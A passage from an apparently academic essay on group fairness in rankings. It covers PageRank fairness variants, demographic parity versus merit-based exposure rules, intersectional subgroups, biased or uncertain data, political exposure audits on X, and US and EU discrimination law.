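One could object that these one-sided views need no correction, because a reader who buys three conservative books has shown what she wants, and a shop that sends her liberal ones to balance its figures serves her badly. Wang and colleagues come close to this position when they say that the restart vector models the user's interests and should stay unchanged, though they still try to balance where the walk goes next.

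The objection seems right for matters of taste and opinion, but it is weaker when the scores affect other people's chances. If an editor looks for reviewers close to a known author, and that author has only worked with men, women miss out because of the author's habits. The objection also depends on links reflecting free choices, but people may have bought two books together because the shop suggested it.

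Someone who accepts the objection can still want parity in the total. Fairness-Sensitive PageRank and post-processing can achieve it without changing any node's personalised scores, but reweighting or adding links changes them.

### Choosing the wrong members

A group can also get its full share when that share goes to the wrong members. Dwork and colleagues made this argument about yes-or-no decisions, and it was one of their main reasons for rejecting parity as a sufficient definition of fairness.

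A firm may deliberately pick unqualified members of a group so that their poor results will justify ignoring the group later, which is called a self-fulfilling prophecy. A firm may also pick weak candidates through carelessness. Some firms reportedly face audits of how many minority candidates they interview, so they interview enough of them but take less care to invite the strongest.

Ignorance can have the same effect. Suppose one group steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while everyone else does the reverse. An employer who looks for talent among finance graduates and accepts equal proportions from both groups gets the less talented members of the first group and the most talented members of the other. Dwork and colleagues attribute this mistake to ignoring group membership.

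The same argument applies to scores. Suppose a website suggests conference speakers in order of score. Four of the ten researchers on it are women, and together they have 0.30 of the total score, while parity requires 0.40. Suppose also that the original scores rank the four women correctly by expertise. Here are three ways to raise the women's share to 0.40.

| | Original | Equal gains | All to the last | Mirror image |
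|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 0.14 | 0.165 | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.105 | 0.08 | 0.095 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Fourth | 0.03 | 0.055 | 0.13 | 0.145 |
| Women's total | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Spearman's coefficient among the women | | 1 | 0.4 | −1 |

The group total is the same in all three corrections, but the order among the women is not.

Something like the third column can happen by accident, although the mirror image would have to be deliberate. Fairness-Sensitive PageRank favoured authors at the edge of DBLP, and Locally Fair PageRank promoted books between the two political sides. These authors and books gained because their positions in the network helped to meet the target.

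Dwork and colleagues' remedy starts from a publicly known distance between individuals, which states how different two people are for the task at hand. Their probabilities of each outcome may then differ by no more than that distance. For scores, the corresponding rule is

|x(i) − x(j)| ≤ d(i,j)

If the distance d is the original gap in score, equal gains satisfy the rule because all the gaps stay the same. Giving the whole gain to the fourth woman breaks it, because she and the third woman were 0.02 apart and end up 0.08 apart. But reversing the order of the scores while keeping the same gaps also satisfies the rule, because it limits only how differently two people may fare, not which of them does better.

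When parity has to be imposed, they therefore add a matching step. A program matches each member of the protected group to the most similar people outside it, while covering the outside group evenly. Each member then gets the outcomes of her matches, so the two groups receive the same mix of outcomes, as parity requires. If similarity is measured by expertise, the strongest women get roughly what the strongest men get. A firm that wanted to favour the weakest women would have to favour the weakest men too, which would hurt the firm.

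This all depends on a good measure of distance between individuals, and Dwork and colleagues say that justifying one is among the most challenging parts of their framework. In a network, the obvious candidate is the original PageRank score, but those scores come from the same links that produced the gap between the groups. Someone who distrusts the gap therefore has some reason to distrust the order within each group too.

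### Parity by gender and parity by party

Dwork and colleagues also observe that parity for a group does not carry over to its subsets. Consider a parliament of 100 members, scored by who cites whom in speeches:

| | Party A | Party B | Both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 members, score 0.01 | 20 members, score 0.29 | 30 members, score 0.30 |
| Men | 40 members, score 0.49 | 30 members, score 0.21 | 70 members, score 0.70 |
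| Both genders | 50 members, score 0.50 | 50 members, score 0.50 | 100 members, score 1 |

Women have 30% of the seats and 30% of the score, and each party has half of the seats and half of the score. But the average woman in party A has a tenth of the average member's score, and the average man in her party has about twelve times her score.

Once the totals for gender and party are fixed, any one cell in this table determines the other three. If the women of party A fall 0.09 short of their proportional share, the men of party A and the women of party B must each be 0.09 above theirs, and the men of party B must be 0.09 below. This shortfall is 90% of the proportional share for party A's women but only 30% for party B's men, because party B has three times as many men as party A has women.

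Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, studied how a classifier can look fair on each listed group yet treat some combination of those groups very badly. Their condition considers a collection of subgroups defined by the protected attributes and requires the rate of positive decisions inside each subgroup to be within ε of the rate outside it. Applied to mean scores, the same comparison sets the women of party A, who have 0.001 each, against everyone else, who average 0.011.

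Checking four cells is easy, but the collection may contain every subgroup that a rule over the attributes can define. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises a proof by Kearns and colleagues that finding a badly treated subgroup is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance when there may be no perfect rule. This is intractable in the worst case, though ordinary machine-learning methods often succeed. Their training algorithm is a game in which one player looks for the most accurate fair classifier and the other looks for the subgroup it treats worst. In a follow-up, Kearns and colleagues found that common fairness methods often met their targets for each attribute but still left large gaps between subgroups.

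### The cost of constraining every intersection

The direct solution is to give each combination of attributes its own target. If all four combinations in the parliament have their proportional shares, each gender and each party does too, because its total is the sum of its combinations. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) makes the same point about classifiers, using the law of total probability.

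But the number of combinations grows quickly, since m yes-or-no attributes produce 2ᵐ subgroups. Parity on each attribute separately puts only m constraints on the subgroup totals, and the overall sum adds one more, which leaves 2ᵐ − m − 1 totals free to vary. The last column shows the average subgroup size in a network the size of DBLP (13,015 people).

| Attributes | Subgroups | Totals left free by separate parity | Average members per subgroup |
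|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 6,508 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3,254 |
| 5 | 32 | 26 | 407 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,013 | 13 |

The projection in FairRARI takes about the same time however many groups there are, so computing time is not the obstacle. The four groups of Twitch streamers in Kariotakis and Konar's tests were already intersections, though the tests did not use parity targets.

The main drawback of requiring parity in smaller subgroups is that the constraint gradually replaces the ranking. In the parliament, parity by gender and by party requires no change, but parity in all four combinations of gender and party requires moving at least 0.18 of the total score. Splitting groups further can raise this minimum but never lower it. When each subgroup contains one person, parity gives everyone a score of 1/n, regardless of the links.

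Small subgroups cause a second problem for classifiers, which must estimate rates from samples. Zehlike and colleagues note that any method for one attribute with many values can handle several attributes by treating each combination as one value. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) calls this approach insufficient because the combinations multiply and each has too few examples. A PageRank total involves no sampling, but errors in group labels matter more when groups are small. In DBLP, where software guessed the genders, ten wrong guesses would hardly affect the women's total but could change most of a subgroup of 13.

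Many evaluations therefore stop at single attributes. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) reports gaps for each attribute separately and acknowledges that a model can pass such a check while "serving a small intersection badly". For PageRank, Wang and colleagues suggest adding up the fairness losses for several ways of dividing the network, though they have not tested this compromise. A program could then aim for parity by gender, by party and across the four combinations of the two, while accepting small deviations.

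*MANI-Rank* (2022) deals with committees that merge several rankings into one. Its criterion applies the same limit, Δ, to departures from parity for each attribute and for their intersections, and Δ = 0 requires exact parity. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes a study of college admissions that used twelve combinations of socioeconomic status, type of high school and region. The study's algorithm selects strong candidates and gives more places to disadvantaged combinations. Twelve combinations are manageable, but someone had to choose the three attributes that define them.

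*Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (2020) uses a causal model of how the sensitive attributes affect everything else, and ranks on the scores that the model predicts with those effects removed. In one example, which ranks university departments with size and location as the sensitive attributes, small departments appear in the top 20 and the list is more balanced geographically. The method sets no shares, so it doesn't need a separate target for every small subgroup, but the result is only as good as the causal model, which the method takes as given.

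Parity in every intersection of groups still protects only the subgroups that somebody has recorded. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser who must show an ad to HIV-positive people at the same rate as to everyone else, but who mainly wants to reach people with AIDS. The advertiser can meet the required rate by showing the ad mostly to the HIV-positive people who have AIDS.

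## Whether group size is the right basis for a share

Under demographic parity, a group's share depends only on its size. In the job-seeker example, it produces the same lists whether the women are nearly as relevant as the men or almost irrelevant. Singh and Joachims call the constraint "ignorant of relevance" and propose two rules that take relevance into account.

### Shares in proportion to relevance

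Their exposure rule requires each group's mean exposure to be proportional to its mean relevance:

(mean exposure of red) / (mean relevance of red) = (mean exposure of blue) / (mean relevance of blue)

Their click rule has the same form but uses mean clicks instead of mean exposure. It assumes that readers click on an entry if they look at it and find it relevant, so an entry's expected clicks are its exposure multiplied by its relevance.

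Suppose two groups are the same size, and every blue entry has a relevance of 0.8 and every red entry 0.4.

| Rule | Blue share of exposure | Blue share of clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Clicks in proportion to relevance | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The exposure rule helps the blue group twice, because more readers look at its entries and more of those readers then click. The click rule gives the same result as parity here, even though it sounds like a rule about merit. Dividing a group's clicks by its relevance gives the average exposure of its members, weighted by relevance. If all members of a group are equally relevant, this is the ordinary mean, which parity requires to be equal across groups. If relevance varies within a group, the exposure of its most relevant members counts most.

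With logarithmic position weights, no ranking in this example can give the blue group the two thirds of the exposure that the exposure rule requires. The two groups are the same size, and the blue group gets at most 65 percent of the exposure, even if every blue entry is ranked above every red one. Steeper position weights could make it possible to satisfy the rule.

Parity and the exposure rule give similar results when the groups are almost equally relevant. In the job-seeker example, the men have a mean relevance of 0.79 and the women 0.76. The exposure rule gives the men 51% of the exposure and parity gives them 50%, but sorting by relevance gives them 64.5%. Someone who believes in rewarding merit therefore has almost as much reason to object to the sorted list as someone who believes in parity.

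PageRank has no separate measure of relevance, and the disagreement is about whether to trust the links. Someone who trusts them can treat the original scores as the measure of merit, and then no correction is needed.

### Two assumptions about the data

The main reply to the merit-based rules is that measured relevance may be biased. Suppose both groups truly have a mean relevance of 0.8, but a biased measure records 0.4 for the red group. The exposure rule then gives the red group a third of the exposure instead of half. Singh and Joachims take relevance as given, but they warn that estimates learned from clicks can also be biased.

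Zehlike and colleagues explain the disagreement with a framework by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian. It separates people's true qualities, such as intelligence or grit, from what we can measure, such as test scores and grades. Two opposite assumptions connect them:

- "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements are close to the true qualities.
- "We are all equal" means that any difference between groups in the measurements comes from a biased way of measuring.

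People who accept "what you see is what you get" can rank by the measured scores or share exposure in proportion to them, while those who accept "we are all equal" have a reason to require parity. Shen and colleagues apply this distinction to the top places in a network ranking. A group can fairly hold fewer places than its size suggests under the first view, but any systematic shortfall is unfair under the second.

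The measurements alone can't settle the question, because nobody observes the true qualities. Shen and colleagues use citations as an example, since papers by women receive fewer of them in some male-dominated fields. Suppose 100 papers by women have an average of 8 citations each and 100 papers by men have an average of 10. Here is what three different beliefs imply for the share that women's papers should get:

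| Belief | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Citations reflect the papers' importance accurately | 44.4% |
| A tenth of the citations that women's papers deserve are missing | 47.1% |
| The two sets of papers are equally important on average | 50.0% |

The middle row is closest to how Shen and colleagues corrected the school contact diaries, without assuming that the groups were equal. This seems the best option when the data allow it, but their method needs repeated observations of the same links, which most networks don't provide.

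The two assumptions also leave out the case in which the measurement is accurate but the difference is unfair. Zehlike and colleagues cite a Brookings report on the mathematics section of the 2015 SAT, a US college admissions test. The mean score was 598 for Asian, 534 for white, 457 for Latino and 428 for Black test-takers. People often attribute such gaps to inequalities early in life. If that is right, a student from a poor school may know less mathematics by the day of the test, and the test may measure this correctly.

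One could defend parity even if the groups are not equally prepared today. Zehlike and colleagues describe a "luck-egalitarian" view, which holds that people should not lose out because of circumstances beyond their control. One way to apply it is to rank people separately within each group and take a set number from the top of each list. If those numbers are proportional to group size, the result is parity. But this defence gives little support for parity in rankings whose main purpose is to help the reader, such as a list of surgeons.

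### Rankings recovered from biased comparisons

If the groups really are equal and the data are biased, enforcing parity should make a ranking more accurate. Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2026) tested this idea in *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons*, using rankings built from many judgements that each compare two people, such as which of two applicants has the better CV.

They simulated 400 people in two groups of equal size. Skill had the same distribution in both groups, but the judges perceived members of one group as less skilled than they were. If s(i) is the perceived skill of person i, the chance that i wins against j is

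1 / (1 + e^(s(j) − s(i)))

Because of the bias, members of the favoured group won three quarters of their comparisons with the other group. Each method then estimated the order of true skill from the results.

Ahnert and colleagues used the proportional version of Locally Fair PageRank on a network with links from losers to winners. It had the lowest error among the methods that produced a ranking directly, but it slightly over-represented the disadvantaged group at the top. Re-ranking the output of GNNRank, a neural network method, with FA\*IR, the algorithm that requires a minimum proportion in every prefix, gave the lowest error overall. However, when earlier winners were more likely to appear in new comparisons, this combination recovered the disadvantaged group's order less accurately than the other group's.

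Balancing exposure did not always improve accuracy. EPIRA, another re-ranking method, removed the exposure gap with as few swaps as possible and left the error about the same.

These results depend on the simulation's assumption that the groups are equally skilled. Ahnert and colleagues acknowledge that Locally Fair PageRank does well partly because it shares this assumption. A simulation in which the groups differed in skill would have tested what happens when the assumption is wrong.

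Ahnert and colleagues also used real data, in which crowdworkers saw two photographs and chose the older person. The workers tended to judge women as younger than men of the same age. The researchers kept equal numbers of women and men at each age, 4,806 photographs in all, so the groups were equal in age, the quality being ranked. Even so, Locally Fair PageRank was less accurate than the methods that ignore gender. They could not test FA\*IR because the software supports at most 400 people.

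Ahnert and colleagues suggest two reasons: the bias was weaker than in the simulations, with men winning about 63% of comparisons against women, and workers compared each pair only once. The study's abstract says the fairness-aware methods are more accurate, but only the simulations support this. The results from the photographs suggest that parity can lower accuracy even when the groups are equal, if the method is poorly suited to the task or the bias is small.

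### When the data say less about one group

Data can also be unbiased on average but much less informative about one group. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) gives the example of a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. A model estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified. It gives 1,000 of the 10,000 majority applicants a chance of 0.9 and the rest 0.01. It has too little information about the 2,000 minority applicants to tell them apart, so it gives each of them 0.1.

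If these estimates are right on average, 990 majority applicants and 200 minority applicants are qualified. Suppose staff read applications in ranked order and admit every qualified applicant until the college is full. The table shows the expected results of three rankings.

| Order of reading | Applications read | Majority students admitted | Minority students admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance first | 556 | 500 (51% of the qualified) | 0 |
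| Parity by group size | 652 | 489 (49%) | 11 (5%) |
| Equal opportunity | 1,303 | 416 (42%) | 84 (42%) |

Parity gives minority applicants a sixth of the readings, which matches their share of the applicants. But only one in ten of those readings is of a qualified student, compared with nine in ten for the majority, so parity helps minority applicants very little.

The last row follows the rule that Rastogi and Joachims propose. At every point in the list, the rule requires the expected fraction of qualified candidates found so far to be the same in both groups. Their algorithm compares the best remaining candidate from each group and picks the one who keeps the two fractions closest. Staff have to read twice as many applications as under parity, which a college with a small admissions office might not accept.

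A merit-based exposure rule doesn't solve the problem either. In another of the paper's examples, 17 patients with detailed medical records and 8 without them are candidates for a trial, and each group is expected to have four eligible members. Because the groups have equal total relevance, the rule gives them equal total exposure, and the smaller group gets most of the top four places. The fraction of eligible patients found then differs by 0.58 between the groups, compared with 0.50 under parity and 0.15 under the equal-opportunity rule.

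Rastogi and Joachims assume that the estimates are right on average within each group and that the people reading the applications are unbiased. If a biased model halved every minority applicant's estimate, the applications would still be read in the same order, because the rule compares each group only with its own expected total. But a model that underestimates some members of a group more than others could still distort the order.

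### Whose numbers count

Anyone who accepts proportional shares still has to decide which population to count. Kariotakis and Konar count every node in the network. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) lists three targets from the literature: equal shares for all groups, shares proportional to each group's part of the whole collection, and shares proportional to each group's part of the items relevant to a search.

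Suppose a job site lists 1,000 engineers, 200 of whom are women. Of the 150 engineers qualified for a certain job, 45 are women. Women's target share is 20% if we count everyone listed, 30% if we count only the qualified, and 50% if men and women get equal shares.

When relevance is a yes-or-no matter, the exposure rule gives each group total exposure in proportion to its number of relevant members. This is the same as parity among the qualified, so parity and merit are closer than they first seem. People who disagree about how to define "qualified" will also disagree about the target.

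The right population may also be outside the data. Singh and Joachims mention an image search for "CEO", where users may expect the proportion of women to match that among real chief executives. That proportion depends little on how many photographs of women are in the search engine's index. A public service might compare the group proportions in its results with those among all the country's citizens, including those who never use it.

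A share based on group size depends on who is already in the network. In DBLP, parity gives women only 17% of the score because they make up 17% of the nodes. If discrimination has kept women out of computer science, parity among the people in the network doesn't correct for that.

### Adding accounts to gain a larger share

When the target share is based on group size, a group can raise its share by adding accounts. Suppose a network has 100 members, 40 of them red, so parity gives the red group 40% of the score. If the group opens 25 more accounts, it has 65 of 125 members and its target rises to 52%. The 60 blue members then share 48% instead of 60%, so their average score falls by a fifth. If the new accounts end up with 3% of the total, the original 40 red members have 49%, up from 40%.

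A group in a network of n members can raise its share from r to φ by adding n(φ − r)/(1 − φ) accounts, even if nobody links to these accounts or finds them useful.

The exposure rule does not have this weakness if relevance is measured correctly, because a group's total exposure depends on its members' total relevance, and useless accounts add nothing to that. But ordinary PageRank can be manipulated in a similar way, because uniform restarts also treat every account equally. If no links connect the groups, the same 25 accounts raise the red group's share from 40% to 52% even without a parity constraint.

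A platform could count only accounts that belong to verified people, or fix the group sizes as of a date before it announced the rule. Verification would require users to give up some privacy. Fixed sizes would become outdated, and a group that grew for honest reasons could fairly complain.

### Uncertain and arbitrary labels

Calculating group sizes also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Kırnap and colleagues note that this information is often unavailable, expensive to collect or legally restricted. They propose labelling a carefully chosen sample and estimating fairness from it. This helps measure a ranking's fairness but not correct the ranking, which requires a label for every member.

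Researchers often guess people's group labels. Zehlike and colleagues list a data set from the job site XING in which gender was inferred from first names and, where available, profile pictures. Ahnert and colleagues replaced the age and gender labels on their photographs because many were wrong, but they could match only 6,123 of the 9,150 photographs to reliable information.

Even a low error rate can matter for a small group. Suppose software guesses gender correctly for 95% of women and 95% of men in a network where 17% are women. It correctly labels 16.2% of all members as women and mislabels another 4.2%, who are men, as women. Women then appear to make up 20.3% of the network, and about one in five of the people labelled as women is a man. Parity based on these labels sets the wrong target and gives part of the women's share to men. Guessed labels are also unreliable for people whose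 names suit both genders, and usually wrong for people who are neither women nor men.

Some test groups, such as the Slashdot groups that a partitioning program made, have no connection with discrimination. Zehlike and colleagues list tests that treat airlines or astronauts' college majors as sensitive attributes, and they criticise researchers for rarely explaining why a data set suits their definition of fairness. Researchers can use such groups to test whether an algorithm meets its targets and how fast it runs, but not whether the targets are fair, because belonging to such a group gives nobody a claim to a share.

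### Political groups

Political groups differ from groups based on gender or race because people choose to join them and can leave. Their sizes can change within weeks. There are also several established ways to measure their size, and they can disagree widely, as in this invented country with three parties:

| Basis for the share | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes at the last election | 45% | 35% | 20% |
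| Seats in parliament | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Equal time | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Accounts on the platform | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Shares based on votes favour parties that are already popular, and the exposure may help them stay popular. Shares based on seats repeat any distortion in the electoral system. Equal time protects new parties, but it rewards splitting, since party C would get half the time instead of a third if it split in two. Shares based on accounts favour the parties best at recruiting online or creating fake accounts.

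The items in a ranking may not be voters. For the political books, demographic parity bases each group's share on its number of titles, so a publisher could raise the conservative share by releasing more conservative books, even if nobody bought them.

The assumption that "we are all equal", which for gender means that talent has the same distribution among women and men, is also harder to defend for political parties. It would mean that all parties' posts are equally worth reading on average, and few people believe that. But many people would worry even more about a platform that judged the worth of each party's posts and shared out exposure accordingly.

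### What audits of platforms compare with

Audits of political exposure on social media avoid most of these choices by using other baselines. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) studied X (formerly Twitter) for six weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. They created 120 artificial accounts in four groups of 30, which followed left-leaning media and politicians, right-leaning ones, a balanced mix, or nobody. They collected 9.79 million posts from the accounts' "For You" timelines and gave more weight to posts near the top.

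For each recommended author, Ye and colleagues compared exposure in the left-leaning or right-leaning timelines with a baseline, the author's exposure in the balanced timelines. Left-leaning accounts saw more of left-leaning authors and less of right-leaning ones, and right-leaning accounts saw the opposite.

This baseline can't detect a bias that affects all accounts equally. If X showed every user twice as many posts from one party, exposure to that party would double in the balanced timelines too, and the comparison would hardly change. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that balanced accounts may not fully reflect how the algorithm behaves for other kinds of users.

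For the accounts that followed nobody, the table shows how much of the exposure among their most recommended authors went to each side. The rest went to authors without a clear leaning.

| Authors counted | Right-leaning | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 30.2% | 12.9% |
| Top 50 | 35.3% | 22.3% |
| Top 100 | 31.4% | 20.8% |

Ye and colleagues call this a right-leaning bias. They compare the two sides directly, which in effect uses equal shares as the standard. Votes would give a similar standard, because the two main candidates finished within two percentage points of each other, but the number of active authors on each side might give a different one. If right-leaning authors posted more on X or attracted more replies, the algorithm may have passed on an imbalance that already existed. The study can't separate these explanations.

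Other audits compare a personalised timeline with a chronological one. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes an experiment in which Twitter kept a random 1% of users on chronological timelines. Researchers found that the algorithm amplified political content, especially from right-wing sources. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites a later study that found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors in the algorithmic feed.

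The chronological baseline isolates the effect of the algorithm, which parity can't do. But it treats the accounts people follow as a neutral starting point, even though earlier recommendations may have influenced whom they followed. As Ye and colleagues point out, it also can't be used for posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow. Those posts make up about half of the "For You" timeline.

None of these baselines is a group's share of the population, so an audit can find amplification on a platform that satisfies parity and find none on a platform that is far from parity.

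### Proportional targets in US and EU law

Discrimination law generally does not require proportional results, and it limits how far an employer may go to produce them. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance between an employer's workforce and the surrounding community or available workforce (section 703(j)). Section 703(l) forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that corrected test scores to give each group its target share could break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a recruitment site's ranked list.

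Zehlike and colleagues warn that changing a finished ranking may lead to legal challenges, citing *Ricci v. DeStefano*. In that case, New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had violated Title VII, because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for discrimination. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court rejected race-conscious college admissions and repeated that racial balancing for its own sake is unconstitutional.

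EU law is more permissive of targets, especially for gender. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men wherever women were under-represented. It accepted a similar rule in *Marschall* (1997) because that rule allowed exceptions for individual men. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that could favour a less qualified candidate. Directive 2022/2381 set targets for the under-represented sex to hold 40% of non-executive director positions or 33% of all director positions at large listed companies by 30 June 2026. Companies that fall short must give priority to candidates of that sex, but generally only over equally qualified candidates of the other sex.

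Title VII gives political groups less protection because it does not list political opinion. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists it, but the charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, and does not set any party's share of a private platform's ranking.
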